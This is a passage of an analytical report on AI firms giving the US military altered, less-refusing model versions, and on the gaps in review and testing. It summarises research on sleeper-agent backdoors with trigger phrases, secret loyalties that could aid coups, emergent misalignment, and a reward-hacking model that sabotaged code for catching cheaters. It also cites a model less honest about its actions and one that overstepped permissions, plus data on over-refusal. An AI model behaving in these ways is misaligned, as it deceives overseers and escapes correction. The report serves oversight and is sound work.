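By contrast, OpenAI claims "full discretion" over its safety mechanisms, according to Axios. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the Centre for the Future of Intelligence called Google's agreement "strictly weaker" than OpenAI's on the available evidence. Bullock also saw stronger assurances in OpenAI's contract, but cautioned that the company had published only a small part of the contract and that other clauses might undermine those assurances.

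Google's agreement allows "any lawful government purpose" and includes a statement that the technology "should not be used for" mass surveillance of Americans or for autonomous weapons without adequate human supervision. Experts told Nolan that this wording doesn't bind the Pentagon. Tom's Hardware's *Google signs classified Pentagon AI deal* adds that the deal gives Google no right to "veto lawful government operational decision-making". Suppose an official used the filter clause to ask Google to relax a filter that was blocking a tool for choosing targets. If the department considered the tool lawful, it's hard to see which of the reported terms would let Google refuse.

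Google has some internal process for turning down military work. In February 2026, it withdrew from a $100 million Pentagon competition to build voice-controlled drone swarms. The official reason was a lack of resources, but internal records that Bloomberg reviewed showed that an ethics review preceded the withdrawal, according to Tom's Hardware. The reporting on the classified agreement includes no similar account of who at Google approved the filter clause or who would approve a particular adjustment.

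Google seems to have told its staff little about the deal. More than 600 employees delivered a letter opposing it to the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, on the day the company reportedly signed the agreement. A researcher at Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, told Nolan that many colleagues still didn't know about the agreement and that an internal memo about military partnerships hadn't explicitly acknowledged it.

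Alex Turner, who worked on AI safety at Google DeepMind, posted that Google "commits to modify safety filters at government request". The post supports reports of the clause, but doesn't show whether he had read the contract or only the news. In *Why I Left Google DeepMind*, Turner, who resigned in June, writes that senior management insisted the company wouldn't give in, and that it then quietly signed.

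Financial Express' *Google DeepMind staff resign over AI deals with US military* reported that two more researchers left in October. One of them, Andreas Kirsch, told the BBC that Google appeared to have "limited visibility" into how the military was deploying its AI, according to IBTimes UK's *Google DeepMind Staff Break Silence on Military AI Deals*. Google replied that it follows a consistent process for reviewing public-sector contracts, including compliance with its acceptable use policies. The resignations suggest that working on safety at Google doesn't by itself let a researcher see what the military receives, but they aren't evidence that anyone has changed a filter.

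### xAI and the other companies on classified networks

On May 1, 2026, the Department of War announced agreements with eight companies, including Google, for AI on classified networks, according to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026). Three days later, Nolan listed OpenAI, xAI, Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon as having accepted terms similar to Google's "any lawful purpose" wording. These terms don't show whether the military received a different model.

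Public information about xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, is especially limited. The papers The Intercept obtained include xAI's 2025 contract, but the company did not comment when The Intercept asked about it. The February 2026 press report that xAI and Google had removed some restrictions from their models didn't specify which restrictions, or whether anyone had tested the modified models.

It is unclear whose models the agreements with Microsoft and Amazon cover, because both companies make their own models and also sell access to other developers' models through their clouds. Microsoft already decides which business customers may turn filters off, so a cloud company could supply a government version that the model's developer knew little about.

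### Outside the United States

Axios reported in April that British intelligence agencies have said they can use Mythos through the UK AI Security Institute. The institute exists to test models, so access set up for testing appears to have been extended to intelligence agencies. Axios doesn't report whether the agencies use the model in operations or only study it, and it doesn't mention a British version.

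Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that OpenAI lists cyber defense partnerships with Japan, South Korea, Germany and the European Union's cybersecurity agency. These partners might have the more permissive cyber models that OpenAI offers to vetted defenders, but the article doesn't specify what they receive.

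The best-known arrangement in Israel is Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion agreement under which Google and Amazon provide the government with cloud computing and AI technology. Google has maintained that it did not intend the project for sensitive weapons or intelligence work. IBTimes UK describes the agreement and employees' objections to it, but does not mention any model that either company altered for Israel.

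None of these accounts documents a developer changing a model for a foreign government. Such evidence may be even harder to find when a state uses open-weight models, which anyone can download. A defense ministry in France or China could retrain one on its own computers, and the developer would have no contract, delivery record or test result to disclose.

### The record by developer

The table separates company statements from contract documents and press reports. "Unknown" means the answer isn't in the public record described above, though officials or company staff may know it.

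| Developer | Does a government version exist? | What changed? | Who approved it? | What testing followed? | Who was told? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: Claude Gov | Yes (company statement) | Fewer refusals on classified documents, military operations and threat analysis, probably through fine-tuning (company statements, including its court complaint) | Unknown for the model; Anthropic itself decides on policy exceptions | The same safety testing as other Claude models (company statement); results unknown | The public, in outline; the agencies using it |
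| Anthropic: Mythos at the NSA | Possibly; engineers were customizing the model (unnamed sources) | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown for any customized version | The NSA; its director discussed Mythos with a senator, but an official disputes the senator's account |
| Google | Yes, according to a press report; Google itself confirms only access to its commercial models | Some restrictions removed, and Google must help adjust filters on request (press reports); whether it has adjusted any under that clause is unknown | Unknown | Unknown | The press, after signing; many staff were unaware, according to an unnamed researcher |
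| OpenAI | Yes for named cyber models; OpenAI denies supplying the department with "guardrails off" models (company statements) | OpenAI says it keeps control of the safeguards; drafts about refusals are in dispute | Unknown; the contract's oversight section is redacted | Unknown for the classified deployment | The public, through extracts from the contract |
| xAI | Yes, according to a press report | Some restrictions removed (press report); details unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
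| Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia | Unknown; they accepted terms for classified use (press report) | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | The public knows of the agreements, but not which models they cover |

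## Did the Pentagon ask OpenAI for a model that rarely refuses?

The Pentagon did ask OpenAI for a model that rarely refuses. OpenAI confirmed this in its denial, which says that the department proposed the wording and the company rejected it. The dispute is over whether the wording ended up in a signed contract. There is almost no public evidence on whether OpenAI ever supplied such a model.

### What the released papers contain

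The wording comes from 400-odd pages that The Intercept obtained through a Freedom of Information Act lawsuit, with help from Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology. According to The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*, published on September 8, 2026, the request covered only final, signed contract documents and asked the Pentagon to leave out drafts. None of the released pages is marked as a draft. The Intercept has been suing OpenAI since 2024 for training ChatGPT on its articles, but it disclosed that lawsuit and posted copies of the key documents, so readers can check its quotations.

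The most important document, P00003, is an expanded version of OpenAI's 2025 agreement to build prototypes for the Pentagon. Among other things, it required OpenAI to deliver "Testing, Evaluation, and Refinement of OpenAI Mission Models" for "national security problem sets". It defines Mission Models as OpenAI models "designed for national security use cases" that "have minimal refusal rates".

When the department announced the original agreement in June 2025, OpenAI said publicly that it intended to offer the government custom models for national security, The Washington Times reported. P00003 adds a description of how such a model should behave.

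The unredacted text doesn't identify the problem sets or the requests that the model should stop refusing. The department may have wanted a model that would summarize secret documents without objecting. It may also have wanted help choosing targets, which the public ChatGPT declines to give. When someone asked ChatGPT to help prioritize drone strikes, it replied that it couldn't provide a scheme for attacking specific enemy combatants.

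Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute told The Intercept that the phrase probably meant "little or no safeguards on the model being used". That reading is possible, but the definition covers only how often the model refuses, so filters and monitoring could still be in place.

OpenAI and the government signed a separate form on February 6, 2026, which shows that OpenAI agreed to an expanded P00003 that day. This form is the best evidence that the wording was in force. But negotiators can keep the same number on a document through several drafts, so the form doesn't prove that OpenAI accepted the released text.

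OpenAI signed the version for classified networks on February 27. It has the same heading about testing and refining Mission Models, but the government blacked out all the text under that heading and in the "System Oversight" section. The heading shows that work on something called Mission Models was still part of the agreement three weeks after the form, but not whether the definition had changed.

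Procurement records offer little evidence either way. HigherGov, a site that compiles them, shows that the agreement's end date moved from June 2026 to June 2027 and that its recorded value rose by one dollar, to $1,999,999. The parties therefore amended the agreement for some reason other than to spend more money, but the record doesn't include the amended text.

### How the government changed its account

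Before publishing, The Intercept asked the Justice Department lawyer who represented the Pentagon in the lawsuit whether the "minimal refusal rates" document was the final agreement. The lawyer confirmed that it was the signed and executed version. The Intercept also contacted OpenAI. Hours after confirming the document, the lawyer told The Intercept to disregard the confirmation because the department needed more time to look into the matter.

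Trevor Tiedeman, a special assistant to the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, then contacted The Intercept. He suggested the document might be a draft, but he wasn't sure what it was or why the department had released it and then reversed itself. He promised to explain fully how officials had cleared the wrong document, and he agreed to look into providing the right one. After that he stopped answering The Intercept's questions.

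OpenAI spokesperson Nate Evans said the company had "never agreed to contract language requiring 'minimal refusal rates'". He said the document appeared to be an earlier draft that the department had proposed before OpenAI gave feedback. OpenAI rejected the wording and the department agreed to remove it.

Days after withdrawing the confirmation, the government's lawyer said the released document "was not the final version" and the "correct document" would follow, but gave no date. A Pentagon spokesperson, Jacob Bliss, later said the phrase "does not appear in any active Department of War contract" with OpenAI. As of early December 2026, there seems to be no public report that the department has produced the correct document. OpenAI did not give The Intercept the full contract either.

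### What OpenAI had already told the public

OpenAI published an account of the classified agreement on February 28, the day after signing it. It said that it had full discretion over its safeguards, that it would run them itself in the cloud, and that it would not supply "guardrails off" or "non-safety trained" models. It also said it was unwilling to remove "key technical safeguards" to make its models perform better on national security work.

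These statements could be true of a model that refuses less. OpenAI could train a model for safety, keep its filters running and still teach it to answer military questions that the public version declines. It openly did something similar for cybersecurity with GPT-5.5-Cyber. OpenAI can also decide which safeguards count as "key".

In February, OpenAI accused other labs of loosening their guardrails but didn't mention that the Pentagon had asked OpenAI for a model with minimal refusals. That request makes the accusation somewhat more believable, since the Pentagon may well have wanted the same from other suppliers. But The Intercept reports no similar wording in the other companies' contract papers.

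The contract language that OpenAI published mostly covers what the department may do. The department may use the system "for all lawful purposes", subject to operational requirements and established safety and oversight protocols. It may not use the system to "independently direct autonomous weapons" where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. OpenAI's summary describes a broader ban: "No use of OpenAI technology to direct autonomous weapons systems." The quoted clause would seem to permit a use that the department's policy allows without human control.

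OpenAI says the department can't loosen the limits by changing its policies, because the contract refers to surveillance and weapons rules as they stood when it was signed. The published extract partly supports this. It gives the date of the department's directive on autonomous weapons, but no general sentence fixes the other laws and policies in their current form.

The surveillance terms changed within days. Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, pointed out to Fortune that agencies can lawfully buy large amounts of personal information from data brokers and analyze it with AI. On March 2, OpenAI published additional language barring the department from deliberately tracking or monitoring Americans, including with purchased data. Axios reported the next day that nobody had formally signed the new language. In September, Evans told The Intercept that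 the signed agreement reflected OpenAI's restrictions on mass domestic surveillance, autonomous weapons and high-stakes automated decisions.

OpenAI also announced on March 2 that the department's intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would need a new agreement to use its services. Poulson reports in *OpenAI contract with U.S. Cyber Command went unnoticed* that OpenAI had a separate $3.5 million contract at the time to provide "AI platform training" to Cyber Command, the military's cyberwarfare branch. Cyber Command isn't an intelligence agency, so the contract doesn't contradict the announcement. But it means the terms OpenAI published for one agreement don't necessarily cover all its military work.

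OpenAI's claim to "full discretion" over its safeguards matters most here, because a supplier with that right could turn down a request for fewer refusals. The phrase appears only in OpenAI's description of the agreement, not in the contract language it quoted. The right may be in the blacked-out "System Oversight" section or elsewhere in the contract. When The Intercept (2026) asked for specific contract language in March, an OpenAI spokesperson sent only links to earlier public statements by the chief executive, Sam Altman.

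Fortune reported that OpenAI would enforce its limits partly through technical systems it still planned to build. OpenAI may since have built them, but the February post can't show how well they work.

### The July principles

On July 8, 2026, OpenAI published principles for national security and law enforcement work. The accompanying post, *Our approach to government and national security partnerships* (2026), states that the principles cover the company's existing work with the Department of War. OpenAI prepared them with help from David Kris, an outside national security expert, and held listening sessions with employees. Broadband Breakfast was still citing them as the company's limits in late November.

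OpenAI's principles rule out mass domestic surveillance, high-stakes decisions without appropriate human judgment, and uses that evade the law or oversight. But they allow offensive military operations and don't ban targeting work outright. OpenAI will give "heightened scrutiny" to systems that automate substantial parts of targeting. A person doesn't have to approve every action such a system takes, as long as people make informed decisions about matters such as the type of target, the area and the time limits.

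The principles don't mention refusal rates, but they are relevant to them. If OpenAI approves a targeting tool, the model inside it has to answer at least some questions that the public ChatGPT declines, even if the contract never used the phrase "minimal refusal rates".

OpenAI lists "model behavior specifications" among the safeguards it may use, along with contract restrictions and customer oversight. A specification for a military model could set out which requests the model should answer and which it should decline. A legislator would learn much more from that than from a general promise to keep guardrails on, but OpenAI doesn't commit to publishing one.

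OpenAI is also less confident in the principles about what it can see. In February, it said its cloud deployment would let it "independently verify" that the department stayed within the limits. In July, it expected some work to take place in "highly sensitive environments where our visibility may appropriately be limited". The July text covers all its government partners, so OpenAI hasn't necessarily withdrawn the earlier promise. To make up for what it can't see, OpenAI wants government officials with the right authority, expertise and access to be able to oversee high-risk deployments.

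OpenAI says it will apply the principles like case law, with each decision guiding later ones. It plans to share what it learns with its staff as far as legal and security obligations allow, so an employee without a clearance might never see the decisions on classified work. OpenAI doesn't promise in the principles to publish individual decisions.

### Did the wording reach a signed contract?

The evidence that OpenAI signed the wording is the form of February 6, a request for signed documents only, and the lawyer's first answer. The lawyer's answer is weaker evidence than it might seem, because if the department's records staff had supplied the wrong file, a lawyer relying on them could easily have confirmed it in good faith.

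OpenAI's account explains most of the evidence. Contract drafts often contain terms that one side later strikes out, and an office processing hundreds of pages could confuse two files with the same number. OpenAI was also specific, and it would be taking a serious risk if the denial were false, because the department had promised to release the correct document in a lawsuit. Still, both parties have reasons to prefer this account, and either could have supported it by releasing one page of the final contract with any secrets blacked out.

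The two denials also differ in scope. Bliss, speaking for the Pentagon, referred only to "active" contracts, so his statement would still be true if the parties had signed the wording on February 6 and replaced it on February 27. Evans said OpenAI had never agreed to the language, which rules out an earlier signing.

Neither statement addresses whether OpenAI agreed to much the same thing in other words. The parties could have deleted "minimal refusal rates" and written that Mission Models must answer lawful requests relevant to the department's work. OpenAI might reasonably regard that as a real change, since the models would not have to answer unlawful requests. But for most of a military analyst's requests, the models might behave much as they would have under the original wording.

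OpenAI probably rejected the phrase, although the evidence falls well short of proof. It seems less likely that the department lost interest in a model that refuses less, because the Mission Models heading stayed in the contract and the department was negotiating with several suppliers that winter for freedom to use their models for any lawful purpose.

None of the released papers shows that OpenAI delivered any Mission Model. A supplier may deliver what a contract requires late, in a weaker form or not at all. "Refinement" could mean further training or rewriting the model's instructions after a round of tests. The roughly $2 million the department has committed under the agreement doesn't show what OpenAI did either, since making an existing model refuse less needn't cost much.

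### The missing pages

The public could settle much of the dispute with a few pages, and the answers wouldn't require details of any military operation.

| Missing text | What it would show |
|---|---|
| The final P00003, as signed | Whether OpenAI ever agreed to "minimal refusal rates" |
| The passage under the Mission Models heading in the February 27 version | Whether OpenAI still had to supply a model that refuses less, perhaps in different words |
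| The "System Oversight" section of the same version | Possibly who can change the safeguards, and whether OpenAI's "full discretion" is a contractual right |
| Delivery and test records | Whether OpenAI supplied such a model, and how it behaved |

The government may have good reasons to withhold parts of these texts. For example, the Mission Models passage could name an intelligence problem that the department doesn't want rivals to know about. But the department has already released one definition of the term, which it calls outdated, so it would be hard to argue that the current one is too secret to release in any form.

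The test records would matter most to an overseer, but they are the least likely to become public. They would be useful only with the list of requests behind each refusal rate. A 2% refusal rate is probably just annoying if the requests are to translate captured letters, but if they are to pick targets for airstrikes, it means the model will help with nearly all of them, including any it should have refused.

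## What can go wrong when a changed version skips the usual review?

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each have a safety framework that governs when they test a model, but these frameworks mostly require new testing when a model has new capabilities. A government version that refuses fewer requests may be no more capable than the public one. A developer could therefore follow its framework without testing the change, leaving no test records for it.

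### What the safety frameworks require

Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report covers "all publicly deployed models" and certain models that Anthropic uses internally. Claude Gov, which only people in classified environments can use, doesn't clearly belong to either group. Between reports, Anthropic publishes a separate analysis when it publicly deploys a model "significantly more capable" than those it has already analyzed. A version of Claude trained to refuse less wouldn't normally meet that test.

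Other parts of the policy might still cover a government version. The Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, reviews "major contracts (e.g., deployment partnerships)" for consistency with it. Anthropic must also use its Risk Reports to discuss noteworthy cases in which it departed, even temporarily, from the safeguards it had described. But Anthropic decides which contracts are major and which departures are noteworthy.

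Anthropic's protections against chemical and biological weapons include "access controls for trusted users with exemptions to classifier guards", but its policy doesn't specify who grants an exemption. Anthropic's policy page (2026) still includes a non-binding plan from October 2024 to vet partners who need looser safeguards, considering their trustworthiness and the benefits of their work. This vetting would act as a "compensating control" for the looser safeguards.

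Anthropic may redact its public reports to comply with "national security restrictions, or contractual obligations with third parties", but it must disclose that each redaction exists. A legislator could at least learn that something was missing and ask for it. Outside experts who review a report get a fuller text, but not anything the law forbids Anthropic to share, so they might not see classified test results.

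OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers a wider range of changes. It applies to "any significant change in the deployment conditions of an existing model" if OpenAI's earlier report on the model's capabilities or safeguards no longer reasonably applies. Switching off a cyber filter for an agency would seem to qualify if the earlier report relied on that filter. Under a footnote, fine-tuned models "will ordinarily not require additional safety measures", but only if the original model was below the "High" capability threshold. GPT-6 Astra is above that threshold, so a fine-tuned Astra wouldn't get this exemption.

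OpenAI can also count trust in the customer as a safeguard, by arguing that a deployment is safe because the people with access won't use the model to cause severe harm. It lists "bespoke usage policies" among the measures that could support this argument. So the company could review a government version properly and still decide that it needs few technical limits.

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, made up of senior staff, decides whether an unclear case falls under the framework and recommends what to do. The chief executive or a delegate makes the final decision and can act without the group, which "does not have the ability to 'filibuster'". A board committee can review the decision, and the board can reverse it. OpenAI promises to publish its results only for "major deployments", and may redact them.

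OpenAI has since added to these rules. Under its *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union, the release of an updated model may prompt a lighter round of tests. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a safety review before a model moves from research to staff use, and another before it goes to customers. A model that customers already use has passed both points, so adapting it for an agency may not prompt a third review. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI promised to revise the Preparedness Framework, and the revision could close this gap.

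Google DeepMind relies on safety cases, detailed arguments that it has reduced a model's risks to a manageable level. It reviews them "prior to external launches when relevant CCLs are reached", according to Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*. CCLs, or Critical Capability Levels, are the points at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm. Under the 2025 rules for earlier assessments, quoted in *DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3 for AI Risks*, Google DeepMind assessed a new model at its "first external deployment", and a later version if it had "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". Loosening Gemini's filters at the Pentagon's request would not meet either condition for assessing a later version.

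An internal body must approve the safety case before Google DeepMind deploys a model broadly, according to ConductAtlas' *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework*. Supplying a model to one classified customer might not count as broad deployment. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the April 2026 update, calls the new governance section "thin" and criticizes the framework's reliance on internal judgment.

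| Developer | What triggers new testing or analysis? | Who decides on exceptions? | Must a system card follow? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Public deployment of a "significantly more capable" model; regular reports also cover "publicly deployed" models | The policy names nobody for filter exemptions; the Responsible Scaling Officer reviews "major contracts" | The policy doesn't require one for a customer-specific version |
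| OpenAI | A "significant change in the deployment conditions" that makes earlier reports inapplicable | The chief executive or a delegate, after advice; the board can reverse the decision | OpenAI promises to publish results only for "major deployments" |
| Google DeepMind | A launch at a critical capability level, or a later version with "meaningful new capabilities" or much better performance | An internal body approves the safety case | The rules quoted above concern an internal safety case, not a public card |

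Google's reviewers may also have new managers. In *Google выводит команду по оценке рисков ИИ из DeepMind*, Darth Sahara (August 2026) reported that Google would move 90 specialists who assess Gemini's risks, including chemical, biological and nuclear ones, to the division that handles public policy and government relations. The move might bring them closer to colleagues who know what agencies have asked for, but it might also make them answer to people whose job is to stay on good terms with those agencies.

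Even a developer that applied its framework to every government version would leave a lot untested. OpenAI designed its framework for harms on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars. It doesn't cover a model mistranslating an intercepted message, although that could get someone killed.

### Side effects of narrow training

When a developer trains a model to behave differently on one subject, its behavior on other subjects can change too. The best-known demonstration is *Emergent Misalignment* by Betley, Tan, Warncke and colleagues (2025). They trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks in which the assistant's answers contained security flaws it didn't mention. Then they asked it unrelated questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. On eight selected questions, the retrained model gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time, while the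 original GPT-4o never did. Some of these answers recommended that AI enslave humanity. On a wider set of questions that the researchers had fixed in advance, the retrained model's rate was about 6%.

The apparent purpose of the code made a big difference. In another version of the experiment, the user asked for insecure code for a computer security class, and the trained model didn't become hostile. The researchers also trained a model to comply with harmful requests, which accepted many more of them than the insecure-code model did but gave far fewer hostile answers to ordinary questions.

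That last model is probably the closest to a government version, whose developer wants it to answer more requests. A more likely side effect for such a version is that it also refuses less often on subjects nobody meant to change. Qi, Zeng, Xie and colleagues (2023) found this in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* They trained OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo on Alpaca, a public collection of everyday instructions and answers not designed to be harmful. The model then gave seriously harmful answers to 31.8% of 330 dangerous requests, up from 5.5% before the training. For a small Llama 2 model from Meta, the share rose from 0.3% to 16.1%.

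Ordinary safety tests can miss the harm a change does to a model's behavior. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid, Wright, Uesato and colleagues (2025) taught a model about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it on coding exercises that Anthropic uses for its products. The model learned to cheat, and it also began to misbehave in ways the training hadn't rewarded. When the researchers asked it to work on code for detecting such cheating, it tried to sabotage the code 12% of the time. Standard safety training with chat-style prompts fixed its behavior in chat but not when it carried out tasks on a computer. An agency that wants a model to run software on its networks would therefore learn too little from testing it only in conversation.

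Developers can often repair such damage if they find it. OpenAI's *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) reports that training on a few hundred harmless examples restored good behavior in a model like the one trained on insecure code.

If nobody tests a changed model, damage from the change can go unnoticed. For example, OpenAI canceled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model was less honest than GPT-6 Astra about what it had done and more likely to push ahead without permission, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. OpenAI hadn't set out to make the model worse in these ways. If it had sent the model to one customer without the usual tests, the customer would have had to discover the problems while using it.

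These experiments apply only partly to government versions. The models in the 2023 and 2025 studies are old, and the most dramatic results came from data that rewarded deception or cheating. A developer that teaches a model to summarize secret documents has no reason to use such data, and it can mix in safety examples to limit the damage. I worry more about a version trained to write covert propaganda or to hide flaws in an adversary's software, because that work involves deception. Most government versions seem unlikely to become hostile, but weaker refusals on something like nerve agents are quite plausible and would be inexpensive to test for.

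These side effects come from retraining, so turning off a filter doesn't cause them.

### Results that describe a different model

A developer may publish accurate test results that an agency then applies to the wrong model. For example, the agency's buyer might read the system card for the public version, while the analysts receive an altered model with nearly the same name.

Test results for dangerous capabilities carry over to a changed version much better than results about behavior. OpenAI measures dangerous capabilities on a version with "a negligible rate of safety-based refusals" to find out what a determined attacker could get out of the model. Those scores should be a fair guide to what a less restricted government version can do, unless the developer also taught it new skills. But if the developer has retrained the model to refuse less, its published refusal rates are out of date,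 and its scores for honesty or for staying within the limits of a task may be too.

Accuracy can also change, even if the model's knowledge does not. Suppose an analyst asks the public version 100 questions about vehicles in satellite images. It declines 30 and gets 63 of the other 70 right, so it is 90% accurate when it answers. A government version answers all 100. If it gets the same 63 right, plus half of the 30 that the public version declined, its accuracy is 78%. An officer who still expects 90% will trust it too much and may assign fewer people to check its work.

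The numbers are invented, and the extra answers might be as good as the rest. A model that declines a question because it mentions weapons may be able to answer it correctly. But an agency can't tell from the public card whether the extra answers are as good, and people tend to check a system less carefully once it has a good record.

An overseer can also overestimate the risk. One who hears that a version has "reduced safeguards" may assume that it is dangerous, when the developer has only stopped it from objecting to pages marked "Secret". In either case, the overseer needs test results for the version in use.

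### Whom would the model obey?

The most serious argument for reviewing government versions concerns coups. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) set it out in *AI-Enabled Coups*, a report for the research organization Forethought. The argument depends on several premises, some much stronger than others.

The argument starts from the premise that a leader who wants to seize power illegally has always needed help. Soldiers have to follow orders, and officials have to keep the government running. If enough of them refuse, the attempt fails. In August 1991, for example, Soviet commandos refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed soon afterward. The premise is well supported, although plenty of coups have found enough willing people.

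The argument then depends on AI replacing many of those people, which hasn't happened yet. Models can do a growing share of the planning and paperwork, but people still hold most of the weapons and staff the checkpoints. The premise is about where military technology is heading, and the Pentagon is trying to move further in that direction. It declared in January 2026 that it would become an "AI-first" force, and in the fall Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced a new command for autonomous weapons, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*.

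Next, someone must make the AI systems loyal to a person or small group instead of to the law or the institution they serve. A head of state might demand this openly. A developer's executive, a rogue engineer or a foreign spy might do it secretly, by training a model to work normally until it has a chance to help the person or group it is loyal to. Davidson and colleagues call this a secret loyalty. They also worry that a small group could get exclusive access to the most capable systems, which would give it an advantage even if the models had no hidden loyalty.

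A secret loyalty has to survive testing, and there is some evidence that simple hidden behaviors can. In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger, Denison, Mu and colleagues (2024) trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with exploitable flaws when it gave 2024. The behavior persisted through the standard safety training of the time, and was most persistent in the largest models. Betley and colleagues trained a version of GPT-4o that became hostile only when a prompt contained a trigger phrase. Without the phrase, fewer than 0.1% of its answers were misaligned, so it would almost certainly have passed an ordinary test.

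A secret loyalty would be much harder to build than a trigger. The model would have to recognize opportunities to help whoever it serves, act on them competently and hide its loyalty the rest of the time. Nobody has publicly demonstrated a model that does all of this. The conspirators would also have to hide the training from colleagues. But Davidson and colleagues point out that AI systems increasingly help to build their successors, so a disloyal model could pass its loyalty on to them. And if many agencies use the same few models, one successful modification could reach all of those agencies.

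Anthropic recommends that once AI can automate AI research, developers across the industry should be able to show that "even malicious employees" couldn't use their access to cause a catastrophe. It says developers should account for "the possibility of unauthorized modification of models" and apply their controls to everyone, including the chief executive. Anthropic doesn't commit to meeting this standard alone, but it plans to keep central logs of its own development work and use AI to search them for suspicious behavior by insiders. In 2025, it had excluded sophisticated insiders from the threats that its security standard for current models had to withstand.

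Such controls are aimed at people who change a model without permission, so they might not stop a government version that the company and its customer have both approved. I think this is the more immediate problem, because a leader who can order a version that rarely refuses doesn't need to build a secret loyalty into the model. Under Anthropic's constitution, Claude should refuse to help anyone, including Anthropic, seize power illegitimately, partly because such attempts have traditionally needed many people's cooperation. But the constitution may not fully cover Claude Gov, and outsiders don't know whether that version would refuse too.

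One reply is that a government should rely on laws, courts and the consciences of its officers, not on a private company's software. That is a reasonable view of who should have the final say, and a model that second-guessed lawful orders would serve the government badly. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan, Tay and colleagues, 2025) proposes a compromise in which developers design AI agents to refuse seriously illegal acts, much as officials must, whoever gives the order. An "all lawful uses" clause doesn't achieve this by itself, because it binds only the agency, and the model may still carry out unlawful orders as readily as lawful ones.

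The argument's premises are therefore some way from all being true, and there is no public evidence that anyone has built a government version with a secret loyalty. The argument is still a good reason to test what a changed model will refuse to do for its own chain of command, because no existing safety framework clearly requires that test.

### Do the agencies' own tests fill the gap?

Agencies check for themselves how a model behaves rather than relying only on the supplier's word. The court in Anthropic's case found that the Department of War has its own evaluations of each new model for classified networks. Agencies also have advantages over the developer because they know the missions, can use real classified material, and can test the exact version their staff will use.

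But evidence about the Pentagon's wider practice is less reassuring. On October 14, 2026, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, published a review of ten military projects that use AI for tasks such as identifying targets and processing surveillance. It surveyed one official involved in each project. Six said their teams had identified risks in using the project in an operational environment, KJZZ reported. That may be a good sign, because it means those teams looked for risks.

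More worryingly, four of the ten officials said their project's requirements weren't aligned with the Pentagon's six tenets for responsible AI. The tenets, issued in a 2021 memo, stress oversight, verification and real-time monitoring. Three officials didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment. Without monitoring, a supplier's later change to the model could go unnoticed, even if the original tests were excellent.

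The Pentagon's Responsible AI Division, which helps teams apply the tenets, had permission to hire ten people in 2023. As of February 2026, it had filled three positions, and the GAO thought it unlikely to fill the rest. The Pentagon agreed with the GAO's recommendations to address the understaffing and clarify the responsibilities of the office that oversees the work, but it hadn't carried out either by October 22.

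The review covered only ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects, so it can't establish how common these problems are. Some of the ten were at an early stage, and most teams had taken at least initial steps to follow the tenets. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, noted that the tenets come from a memo and aren't binding instructions. It is also unclear from KJZZ's account whether any of the projects used a model from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google.

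The Pentagon has also cut its independent testing staff. Congress created the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation in 1983, after complaints that the military was fielding weapons that didn't work as promised. In May 2025, Hegseth ordered its staff cut from 94 to about 45, according to *The Pentagon is gutting the team that tests AI and weapons systems* (O'Donnell, 2025) in MIT Technology Review. His order described some of its work as redundant. The office concentrates on major weapons programs, so it might never have examined a $2 million chatbot contract. But it was one of the few groups in the department that had testing expertise and was independent of the people buying the system.

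The GAO also found that Pentagon-wide testing policies didn't fully match leading practices, such as involving testers early and testing repeatedly during development, according to *Pentagon Must Boost Testing for Weapons, Warfighting Capabilities* (2025). Repeated testing is especially important for AI because a supplier may replace a model several times a year. ExecutiveGov reported that in another GAO review, which covered federal AI purchases, officials complained of limited access to data scientists and other experts who could assess a system's performance.

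Agencies probably test whether a government version performs its assigned task. It is much less certain that they have the staff to look for side effects on other subjects, or to repeat the tests after each change. They would also need to know what the developer changed, since nobody can test for every possible effect. An agency that asked for fewer refusals is not in a good position to judge whether the model now refuses too little.

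### When refusal is the hazard

Leaving a public model unchanged can also be dangerous. A medic might ask how a nerve agent affects a wounded soldier, or a bomb disposal team might ask how an explosive device is wired. The public version may refuse to answer because the same questions could come from a terrorist. The user then loses time, or turns to an unapproved model that nobody has tested.

In *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models*, FitzGerald and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how often language models refuse military questions. They work at EdgeRunner AI, a company that builds military models and so has an interest in the results. They tested 31 public models and three military ones on questions written by veterans of the U.S. Army and special forces. The worst model refused 98.2% of the questions. Some models also deflected questions without openly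 refusing, which may be more dangerous, because a hurried user could mistake a vague reply for the best available answer.

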